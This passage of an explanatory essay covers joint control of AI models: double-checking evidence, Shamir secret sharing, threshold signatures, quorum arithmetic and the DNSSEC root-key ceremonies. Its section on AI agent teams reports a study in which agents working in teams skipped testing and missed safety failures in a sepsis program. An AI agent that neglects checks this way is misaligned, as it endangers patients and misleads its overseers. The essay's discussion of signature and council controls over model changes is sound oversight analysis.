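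Westbrook and colleagues found that primed checking added little in the hospital they studied. Their sample included only 36 independent checks, too few to show what independent checking would achieve, so the study doesn't show that double-checking in general fails.

Simulations come closer to showing how often a second checker catches an error, because the experimenter plants the errors and knows how many there are. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), emergency nurses checked medicines alone or in pairs. A wrong dose was caught by 9 percent of nurses working alone and 33 percent of pairs, and a wrong vial by 54 percent of nurses working alone and 100 percent of pairs. Two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose, which takes a calculation to detect, whereas a nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label.

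What the checker is told to look for can matter more than the presence of a checker. A collection of results published by the patient-safety organisation ECRI includes a simulation in which second nurses checked for medicines meant for a different patient. They caught 15 percent of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 percent with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

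Under pressure, even a completed check may miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without recognising the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants typically performed one of the seven items that a double-check should include.

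*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies. Ten examined what affects whether nurses carry out the required checks, and four examined ways to improve compliance. Common reasons for lapses were interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the medicine carried little risk. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

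The CHARMED trial, which ACEP Now reported in 2018, complicates the case for independent checks. Emergency doctors in France met several times a day to review each other's patients. Errors, including near misses, affected 6.4 percent of patients with this cross-checking and 10.7 percent without it. The check was primed, because the second doctor heard the first doctor's account. But doctors discussing a diagnosis can ask questions and suggest explanations that a colleague has overlooked, while a nurse confirming a dose usually only has to say yes. Priming seems to do the most harm when the second person can agree without reasoning.

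### Sharing responsibility, with people and with machines

People may also put in less effort because someone else is there. In an experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard another participant apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed that four others were listening. Sagan's argument about guards who rely on their colleagues depends on the same effect.

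In routine inspection, as opposed to an emergency, the equivalent effect is called social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments designed to study it in pairs of people who searched images for rare targets. The second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks in one experiment (an independent check) but could in the other (a primed check).

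The first checker can be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked on boards that a robot had already inspected. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent similar time and looked at similar areas of the boards, so someone reading a log of the inspections would not have seen that one group was paying less attention.

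Wrong advice from a machine does more harm than an omission. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped less, from 82 to 46 percent.

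A second person does not necessarily catch errors that come from relying on an automated system. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared individuals with two-person crews in a simulated flight task. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss problems that the system failed to report and to follow its incorrect instructions. If both approvers read the same AI-written summary of a change, their approvals may not be independent.

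### AI agents that check less in teams

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as code editors, now do much of the work that people would otherwise check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become less careful in groups. The study used five Anthropic models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patients' safety and cost. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent split it among eight coding agents.

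With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others.

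Another model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job. Across the five models, a single agent outscored a team by 24 points, but by only 4 after adjusting for these three behaviours. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the adjusted result is weaker evidence of a cause than the comparison between single agents and teams. In the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only about a sixth of the gap.

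The researchers tried several forms of dual approval, and none reliably closed the gap. In these teams, a coding agent could not finish its part until a reviewer had approved it. Some teams had a separate reviewer for every coder, some had coders review each other, and others had a manager review everything. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap either, nor did a group chat.

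A safety lead, a coding agent that the manager made responsible for the finished program's safety and allowed to change any file, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the average score by 26 points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety requirements document, the gain was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy across both programming tasks. In the recommender task, the lead alone made almost no difference, while the combination recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

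In a further test, teams of AI agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. For one model, Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead with authority over the team and a place outside the chain of delegation raised the proposals above the ethical standard of a single agent working alone. A custodial council would hold a similar position, although the lead in this test was another copy of the same model.

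The results are a problem for anyone who wants to divide control of an AI system, because what helped was giving one agent responsibility for the whole and the power to change any part of it. That is close to the unilateral power that dual approval is supposed to prevent. An organisation can avoid this by making one person responsible for checking the entire change and letting that person stop it, but not release it alone. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and they studied only one developer's models.

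### When a second approval adds protection

Suppose that a maker working alone gets a share *e* of changes wrong. With a checker behind them, makers may take less care, so their error rate becomes *e′*. The checker catches a share *c* of the errors. The share of changes that are wrong and still go through is then *e′*(1 − *c*), and the second approval reduces errors only if

*c* > 1 − *e*/*e′*.

If the maker's error rate stays the same, a checker who catches any errors reduces the number that get through. If the maker's error rate rises from 2 to 2.5 percent because the maker relies on the checker, the checker must catch more than a fifth of the errors to improve on the original rate. The 15 percent that nurses caught with an ordinary checklist would not be enough.

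The catch rate depends on how many errors the checker can see. Let *s* be the share of errors that every checker misses for the same reason, as happened with the loan software at Citibank. If each checker independently misses a share *m* of the remaining errors, then *k* checkers together miss a share *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ of all errors. The table uses an illustrative *m* of 10 percent.

| Errors that deceive every checker | Missed by one checker | Missed by two | Missed by three |
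|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 28% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

When a fifth of errors would get past any checker, a third checker catches almost no additional errors, and no number of checkers can bring the missed share below 20 percent. Giving the second checker different evidence works better because it reduces *s*. That evidence could have been the total leaving the bank at Citibank, and a confirmation from the exchange at Barings. If the second checker works from the maker's summary, *s* stays high however careful the checker is.

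Deliberate attacks need a separate calculation. If an attacker gains control of the maker's account with probability *a*, and after that gains control of the checker's with probability *b*, the attack succeeds with probability *ab*. A second approval therefore divides the risk by ten if *b* is one in ten, but does nothing if *b* is one. Keeping both sets of credentials on the same network or letting one employee hold both roles pushes *b* towards one. An executive who can dismiss the checker has a similar effect without stealing any credentials. The Fed's telephone calls lowered *b* by moving part of the approval off the network.

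Checks also take time and delay good changes. In the hospital Westbrook and colleagues studied, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If both figures held in the same hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That might be worthwhile for a drug that can kill a patient, but hardly for a mild painkiller.

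The developer in the earlier example, whose chief executive wants a new specification and a retrained model, could meet these conditions for the retraining. The safety officer or the council would need to test the finished weights with questions the training team had not seen, before reading the team's own results, and from accounts the chief executive's staff could not reset. This testing takes days, which is practical for a new model. For routine edits to a system prompt, software could compare the text on the servers with the approved text, much as a checksum does for weights.

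## How a key is divided and how many holders should have to agree

An administrator can defeat a bank's maker-checker rule by giving one employee both roles. A cryptographic key is harder to bypass, because even an administrator cannot decrypt a file or produce a valid signature without it. To put the key under joint control, its owners have to divide it so that no holder can use it alone.

Mechanical locks are a poor way to require that several people agree. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Each possible group of five must lack the key to a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that arithmetic could enforce the same rule with one number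 per person.

### Secret sharing with three holders

In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the height of a straight line at zero, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can work out the line from their points and read off the secret, but one holder alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, and 13 becomes 2. The dealer, who divides the secret, picks a random slope, say 3. The line is 7 + 3*x*, and each holder gets the line's value at a different point.

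| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then go back one step from holder 1's share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope from 5 − 2 and go back two steps from holder 2's share, to 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11. They halve this to get a slope of 3, and the secret is again 7.

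Holder 1 alone knows only the number 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10, and if it were 4, the slope would have to be 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help holder 1, because the share contains no information about the secret. A secret with eleven possible values is easy to guess, so real schemes use a prime number large enough to make guessing impractical. For a quorum of three, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and larger quorums use more complicated curves.

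Shamir recommended issuing one share fewer than twice the quorum, such as five shares for a quorum of three. If two of the five shares are lost, the owners can still recover the key from the other three, and a thief who copies two of those three learns nothing about the key.

The owners can also replace the shares without changing the secret. A new line, 7 + 5*x*, gives the shares 1, 6 and 0. A thief who took holder 1's old share last year and holder 2's new one today would calculate 3 instead of 7. But two former holders who kept their old shares could still recover 7. An organisation that replaces its key holders should therefore also change the key, unless it is sure the old shares no longer exist.

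The scheme is still vulnerable because the dealer knows the secret and could keep a copy, and because the holders have to reveal their shares to recover it. If holder 1 announces 10 first, holder 2 can falsely announce 3, so that the group calculates 6 while holder 2 privately calculates the correct secret, 7. Verifiable secret sharing, a later refinement, adds checks that expose a false share.

Shamir's example was a machine for signing company cheques. It accepted cards from any three executives, built a temporary copy of the signing key, signed the cheque and destroyed the copy. A dishonest executive needed two accomplices. But the machine briefly held the entire key, so someone who had tampered with it could have kept a copy.

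### Signing without assembling the key

A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST (2025) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties produce a signature together while the private key stays divided among them.

This is possible because each holder can do part of the calculation with one share. In the example above, the secret is twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share, which is 20 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. A Schnorr signature, a common type, includes a number *z* = *r* + *cs*, where *r* is a random number used once, *s* is the private key, and *c* is a number computed partly from the message. Suppose *c* is 4, and the two holders choose 5 and 9 as their random numbers. Holder 1 computes 5 + 4 × 20 = 85, or 8 modulo 11. Holder 2 computes 9 − 4 × 2 = 1. They publish these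 results, which add up to *z* = 9.

Someone with the whole key would get the same answer, since 5 + 9 + 4 × 7 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11. The random numbers hide the shares, so neither holder learns the other's share or the key. Real schemes use very large numbers and extra steps to stop a dishonest holder from exploiting the exchange.

The holders don't need a dealer. Each one draws a random line and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points for its own position. The totals lie on a new line whose secret nobody has seen.

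A custody guide from the blockchain project Ethereum describes a bank that uses this method to transfer bonds. Its compliance, operations and treasury departments each hold a share of the key, and two must take part in signing. When operations requests a transfer, software called a policy engine checks the recipient and amount, then sends the request to compliance for approval. Two computers then produce the signature together. The guide warns that a quorum of colluding holders controls the key, and that a faulty policy engine can release signatures the bank's rules forbid. The signature would be valid in both cases. All three departments also belong to one bank, so its chief executive could give an order to every holder.

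A simpler setup may be enough, in which a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device) stores the complete key and signs only after enough holders have identified themselves. Ethereum advises against threshold signing where a single module would meet the need at lower cost. The module is vulnerable to anyone who can reprogram it.

Another approach gives every holder their own complete key and has the receiving device count signatures. Tolkachev demonstrated this on a small microcontroller in *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority*. Its bootloader, the program that runs first when the device starts, rejects a software update unless enough maintainers have signed it.

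Separate signatures would suit an AI developer's servers well. They take up almost no space compared with the model weights, and they show which holders approved a request, whereas a threshold signature looks the same as one person's signature. However, the servers need a current list of the holders' public keys, and anyone who can edit that list can choose the approvers.

### Signatures after the December 2026 warnings

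In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

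Many threshold systems sign with elliptic curves. Adding holders would not protect these systems from an attacker who can calculate the private key from the public one, because that attacker doesn't need any shares. Shamir's method of dividing a secret does not have this weakness, since its security does not depend on any calculation being hard.

Threshold versions of post-quantum signatures are still under development. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designs in January. By November NIST had listed 60 previews, several of them for ML-DSA, its post-quantum signature standard, but the full submissions were still to come. Being listed does not guarantee that a scheme is strong. One preview divides keys for HAWK, a signature scheme that researchers used an AI model to weaken significantly in July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic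 weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

A developer setting up a council now could avoid the wait by having each member sign separately with ordinary ML-DSA. The developer should also be able to replace that scheme later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, because of the episode, readiness is now judged more by the ability to switch algorithms than by confidence in any one of them.

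### Decryption keys and signing keys

A divided decryption key controls who can use a model's weights, because the developer stores them encrypted and nobody can run them until a quorum of holders helps to decrypt them. Developers can also require a joint signature to control which weights or prompts may run. The weights may then be readable, but the servers load only versions that have enough valid signatures.

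| Event | Divided decryption key | Required joint signature |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the encrypted weights | The thief cannot run them | Adds nothing on the thief's own machines |
| An engineer retrains weights already decrypted | No protection | The servers reject the altered weights |
| An engineer edits the system prompt | No protection | The servers reject the edit, if signatures cover prompts |
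| Someone copies readable weights from a server | No protection | Adds nothing on machines that do not check |

A server normally needs a readable copy of the model to run it, and this is the largest gap in a decryption control. Threshold decryption keeps the key divided but still produces a readable model. If the developer encrypts each version under a new key, the holders can refuse to unlock the next version, but they cannot take back one they have already unlocked. The developer may also have kept a readable copy from training. Preventing that would require chips that encrypt the weights during training, as described in the model-locking proposal.

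Signatures depend on hardware that checks them. When a questioner after Tolkachev's talk asked what would stop an approved update from overwriting the bootloader and its keys, Tolkachev conceded that the chip in the demonstration could not prevent this. Requiring several signatures stops one person from releasing an update, but containing malicious code requires hardware that reserves parts of the memory for the bootloader. An AI server has the same weakness if an engineer can replace the software that loads the model. The signature check must be somewhere that engineer cannot alter it, and changing it must also require a quorum.

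When a server checks a file also matters, because if it loads the file a minute later, someone can swap the file in between. A model that the holders approved last year also still has valid signatures, even if they have since learned that it is dangerous. Rollback protection makes devices refuse older versions, but AI developers rely on old versions to undo a bad update. The holders could sign one named fallback version in advance and have the servers refuse all other old versions.

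If holders sign only the weights, someone can still change the prompt and the filters. Signing a single list of the fingerprints of all three is better. Holders also need a trustworthy way to see what they are signing, since thieves have emptied multi-key cryptocurrency wallets by showing the signers a false transaction.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose that each key holder has a 5 percent chance of approving a harmful change and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when a good change needs approval. If the holders act independently, the chance that at least *k* of *n* approve a harmful change is

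*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*.

Here *p* is 5 percent, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* holders from *n*. For 2-of-3, exactly two holders can approve in three ways, each with a probability of 0.05² × 0.95, and all three approve with a probability of 0.05³, for a total of 0.73 percent. With *p* at 90 percent, the same formula gives the chance that enough holders are available, and subtracting that from 100 percent gives the chance of a blockage.

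| Quorum | Harmful change approved | Good change blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

Adding a second compulsory key makes wrongful approval twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the blockages. A 2-of-3 rule, which has one spare holder, produces fewer wrongful approvals and fewer blockages than a single key. A 3-of-5 rule, which has two spares, improves on 2-of-2 in both respects. The Minuteman force also uses spares, accepting the second launch vote from any other crew. The drawback is that there are more people to recruit, brief and protect.

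A majority quorum helps only if each holder is more likely than not to refuse a harmful change. If each holder approves it half the time, a 3-of-5 council also approves it half the time. If each approves it 60 percent of the time, the council approves it 68 percent of the time. In the emergency-nursing simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 91 percent of nurses working alone missed a wrong dose. Five independent checkers with that miss rate, deciding by majority, would approve the dose more than 99 percent of the time.

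Blockages also differ in how long they last. A holder on a flight delays a change by a day, but a lost share is gone for good. If three of five shares of a decryption key disappear, nobody can read the encrypted weights again. Losing signing keys is less serious because the developer can install new public keys on its servers, as long as the procedure doesn't let one person choose the new holders.

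### When the holders fail together

The figures above assume that holders make mistakes independently. Nuclear plant engineers learned to distrust that assumption. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that when it assesses a fault at a plant, a greater potential for common-cause failures often contributes substantially to the risk.

Suppose that 0.5 points of each holder's 5 percent come from a cause that deceives everyone at once, such as a false test report they all rely on. That leaves 4.5 percent for independent mistakes. A 3-of-5 council would approve a harmful change through independent mistakes alone about 0.085 percent of the time, so the total is

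0.5% + 99.5% × 0.085% ≈ 0.58%.

This is five times the 0.12 percent in the table. Adding two members and raising the quorum to four would sharply cut the figure for independent mistakes, but the total would fall only to 0.51 percent. Even requiring all five members to agree would leave the total at 0.5 percent. Halving the shared cause, while keeping five members and a quorum of three, would reduce it to 0.35 percent.

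The calculation is a version of the beta-factor model, which PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes as the most basic model of common-cause failures. The basic model assumes that everything in the group fails when the common cause occurs, and it leaves out separate failures that happen to coincide. It would give 0.5 percent here, and the remaining 0.08 percentage points come from those coincidences. In practice, a common cause may affect only some members. If a misleading report fools three members and leaves two doubtful, a higher quorum would help.

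Shared failures also reduce availability. If a network failure cuts off all five members 1 percent of the time, and each is independently unavailable 9 percent of the time, a 3-of-5 council blocks 1.6 percent of good changes. It would block 0.86 percent if each member were unavailable 10 percent of the time and all absences were independent. Holders with different employers, signing software and sources of evidence are less likely to fail together.

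### The unilateralist's curse

The table leaves out arrangements in which any one holder can act alone, which many organisations have without meaning to. If five engineers can each replace a model, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmful change for a good one, the chance that at least one makes the change is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. With twenty engineers it is 64 percent.

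Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can occur even when no one is selfish or biased. In their model, everyone wants the common good and honestly estimates a project's value, with random errors in both directions. The most optimistic person decides whether the project happens, and in a larger group the most optimistic estimate tends to be further above the truth. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it.

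The curse also works in reverse. When any member can block a project, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic member decides. Under the table's assumptions, a 5-of-5 council would almost never approve a harmful change, but it would block a good one 41 percent of the time just because someone was absent.

A majority vote avoids both problems because it follows the middle estimate. According to Bostrom and colleagues, voting also reduces shared bias if the members' biases are at least partly independent. But they note that giving the decision to one arbitrary member, such as the tallest, would also lift the unilateralist's curse. Their argument is therefore a reason to stop dozens of engineers from each being able to change a model, but a developer could satisfy it by giving the chief executive sole authority. The reason to require several people to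 agree is that a sole decision-maker may be mistaken or may want a model loyal to the company's leader.

People who thought a project was harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so some opponents are missing from a vote held only among those who can. An AI developer's training staff have this bias as a group of voters, since anyone who objected to the work may have left or never applied. This is a reason to include outsiders in the quorum.

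Some unilateral acts turn out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to it presumably thought that was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side. For key holders, much of the dispute disappears if the rules treat speaking and acting differently. For example, a charter can require three approvals to load a model but let any member warn the public alone.

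### How much harm justifies another approval

A developer still has to decide whether three approvals out of five are enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1988), shows how the best quorum depends on what is at stake. In their model, each member of a committee judges every project, and the committee accepts those with at least *k* approvals. Raising *k* keeps out more bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

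Let *p*₁ be the chance that a member approves a good change and *p*₂ the chance that a member approves a bad one. Define *q* = *p*₁/*p*₂ and *r* = (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂). Finally, let *β* be the share of proposals that are bad times the loss from accepting one, divided by the share that are good times the gain from accepting one. The best *k* then satisfies

*r*ⁿ⁻ᵏ *q*ᵏ ≥ *β* ≥ *r*ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ *q*ᵏ⁻¹.

The right-hand inequality means raising the quorum from *k* − 1 to *k* is worthwhile, and the left-hand one means raising it to *k* + 1 is not. In the earlier figures, *p*₁ is 90 percent and *p*₂ is 5 percent, so *q* is 18 and *r* is about 0.105. If one proposal in twenty is harmful, the best quorum for a council of five is as follows.

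| Harm from a bad change, compared with the gain from a good one | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Up to about 7 times as large | Two or fewer |
| 7 to 1,200 times | Three |
| 1,200 to 210,000 times | Four |
| More than 210,000 times | Five |

The ranges are so wide that a rough estimate of the harm is usually enough. A prompt edit that might annoy users for an afternoon needs at most two approvals, while a change that could give one person lasting control of a powerful model might need four. The right quorum also depends on who is making the proposals, because a worse set of proposals requires a larger quorum. If half of all proposals were harmful, three approvals would be best only up to about 65 times.

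Sah and Stiglitz also compare committees with hierarchies, in which a higher level sees only what the level below has approved. A hierarchy needs fewer evaluations, because a reviewer who stops 95 percent of harmful proposals saves the next reviewer from reading them. However, good proposals wait longer because the reviews happen one after another. Another drawback for an AI council is that a member who knows the safety team has already approved a model is making a primed check, the kind that did little to help the nurses in Westbrook and colleagues' study.

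The model assumes that members share the same goals and differ only in judgement, so it does not cover a key holder who wants the harmful change or whose job depends on approving it. A developer also cannot overcome bad judgement simply by adding people. Sah (1991) cites a theorem that unreliable components can make a completely reliable system, but notes that this takes an infinite number of them, at infinite cost.

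### The specification change with divided keys

The developer in the running example wants to retrain its model to give the company's instructions more weight. Its chief executive, its safety officer and the five members of an outside council could each hold one of seven equal keys. A quorum of four would be a poor design, because the chief executive and the safety officer would need only two of the five outsiders to agree. Shamir's suggestion for companies would be worse here, because it lets the president sign alone. It requires three shares to sign and gives the president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one.

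A better rule requires the developer's signature and, separately, signatures from three of the five council members. A decryption key can follow the same pattern. For example, working modulo 11, the dealer could split the secret 7 into 4 for the developer and 3 for the council, then use a parabola to divide the council's 3 among its five members so that any three can recover it. Neither side can recover 7 without the other.

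If the chief executive pushes a harmful change, the council approves it 0.12 percent of the time when its members' errors are independent and 0.58 percent of the time with the common cause. Adding the safety officer's key would cut those figures by a factor of twenty, but only if the officer judged as independently as the outsiders. An officer who signs whatever the chief executive orders adds no protection. The extra key would still raise the chance of blocking a good change from 0.86 to 10.8 percent, because the officer is sometimes away. Giving a deputy a key would reduce that to under 2 percent. The officer's signature also helps against an engineer acting alone, so the developer might keep it for that purpose.

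Who chooses the council matters more than any of this. If two of the five members always side with the chief executive, a harmful change needs only one of the other three to approve it by mistake, and its chance of approval rises from 0.12 percent to 14 percent. Requiring four approvals would lower that chance to 0.73 percent, but absences would then block about 8 percent of good changes.

For this change, joint signatures are more useful than a divided decryption key because the developer's staff already work with readable weights. The council would sign a list of fingerprints for the tested weights, the system prompt and the filters. A chief executive who lost the vote could not then put the same preference into the prompt on servers that check signatures, but the retrained model would still run on machines that don't.

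## Councils that already hold keys: the internet root, escrowed encryption and blockchains

Since 2010, volunteers from around the world have held keys to one of the most important secrets on the internet. They are the closest existing equivalent of the outside council in the running example. They do not work for the organisation that uses the secret, and that organisation normally cannot use it without them.

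### Who holds the internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists the servers for .org, .com, .uk and every other ending. Someone who could forge entries in this file could send people to false websites. A system of digital signatures called DNSSEC lets computers detect forgeries, and its chain of signatures starts from one private key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through a subsidiary that operates as IANA.

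IANA keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 serving key holders from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and China. Seven are "crypto officers" for the California site, seven are crypto officers for the Virginia site, and the other seven hold shares for use in an emergency. IANA picks key holders from internet engineers who volunteer, and bars anyone directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that publishes the root zone. Four of the 21 have served since 2010.

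IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to take part before the device will use the key. If every device failed, five of the seven emergency holders would have to combine their shares to unlock the backups. The higher quorum is appropriate because unlocking the backups would let the holders rebuild the key elsewhere.

Staff and officers meet about four times a year for a signing ceremony, which requires at least nine people according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). Two staff members each know the combination to a different safe. One safe contains the signing device, and the other contains a deposit box for each officer. Opening a box requires both the officer's key and a guard key that the ceremony administrator carries. Each box contains a smart card in a sealed, numbered bag, and three of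 these cards activate the device.

The administrator then loads a request from Verisign containing the keys it will use to sign the root zone for the next three months. To confirm that the request came from Verisign, either a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out its fingerprint, or software traces it back to the previous request. The device signs the keys, and everything goes back into sealed bags and then into the safes.

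IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the script and the software. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer put observing ahead of holding a key. Observers check seals and serial numbers and confirm that staff follow every step. This matters because, as Kim Davies explained in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020), IANA can replace a stolen key if it knows about the theft, so "undetected access is what we are primarily designing against".

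Every officer's smart card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes. The root key's security doesn't depend on the PIN, because a thief would still need three cards, the device and a way into both safes without leaving a trace. The PIN is therefore less careless than it looks, even though it resembles the eight zeros that Bruce Blair said protected the Minuteman missiles.

The officers' power is narrow. They help approve the keys that Verisign will use, and Verisign then signs the contents of the root zone by itself for three months. If the operators wrongly removed a country's domain, the officers would have no vote on it. They could refuse to attend the next ceremony, but that threat is too drastic to be much use in an ordinary dispute, because the signatures would eventually expire and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine addresses worldwide.

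### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In ten years of ceremonies, IANA had solved every problem the same day. On 11 February 2020, however, staff went to fit a new lock to one of the California safes and could not open it. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled into the safe for about 20 hours over two days, setting off its anti-burglary mechanisms. The officers who had travelled to California had flights home, and if too many left there would be no quorum. Davies reported that the ceremony took place four days late.

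The next ceremony was due in Virginia that April, but the pandemic kept most officers from traveling. If each officer independently had a one-in-ten chance of being unable to attend, fewer than three of the seven would be available about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years at four ceremonies a year. Such a shortage occurred in the tenth year because the absences had a single cause. IANA had spread its officers around the world to make collusion harder, and Davies called that dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such an event.

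IANA considered postponing the ceremony, recruiting officers who lived nearby and, as a last resort, leaving the root zone unsigned. João Damas, one of the California officers, thought staff would most likely force open the deposit boxes while everyone else watched, which he considered the least desirable outcome. Instead, four of the seven California officers sent their credentials to four stand-ins in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its subsidiary. The officers followed by video and could interrupt. To delay the next ceremony, the group signed nine months of keys instead of three, and IANA released the signatures to Verisign in three-month batches.

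The ceremony succeeded, but for that day the operator's employees had everything they needed to use the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) still allows this. If the officers cannot come and the signatures are about to expire, staff may drill open the boxes, provided they film it. Intact locks are therefore strong evidence that nobody has secretly used the key, but the locks offer little protection against an operator willing to break them openly. A developer that kept its council's keys in its own building could bypass the council in the same way.

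The operator is limited more by its lack of control over the computers that check the signatures. Internet providers and companies around the world run those computers, and each computer needs a copy of the public key. If IANA's staff made a new root key, it would be useless until those providers and companies installed it. The first replacement of the key was due on 11 October 2017, but ICANN postponed it two weeks beforehand, after Verisign shared data on how ready those computers were, according to CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017). The replacement took place a year later. An AI developer, by contrast, usually runs its own servers, so it could install a new list of approvers on all of them in an afternoon.

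The emergency holders are harder to test than the officers. An ICANN speaker in *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) said that staff try to test the officers' cards at ceremonies but do not regularly test the emergency holders' equipment. Once a year, IANA asks each emergency holder to show that they still have their share. One of them, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. That September, IANA added a procedure for a holder who cannot be reached, which includes naming an emergency contact.

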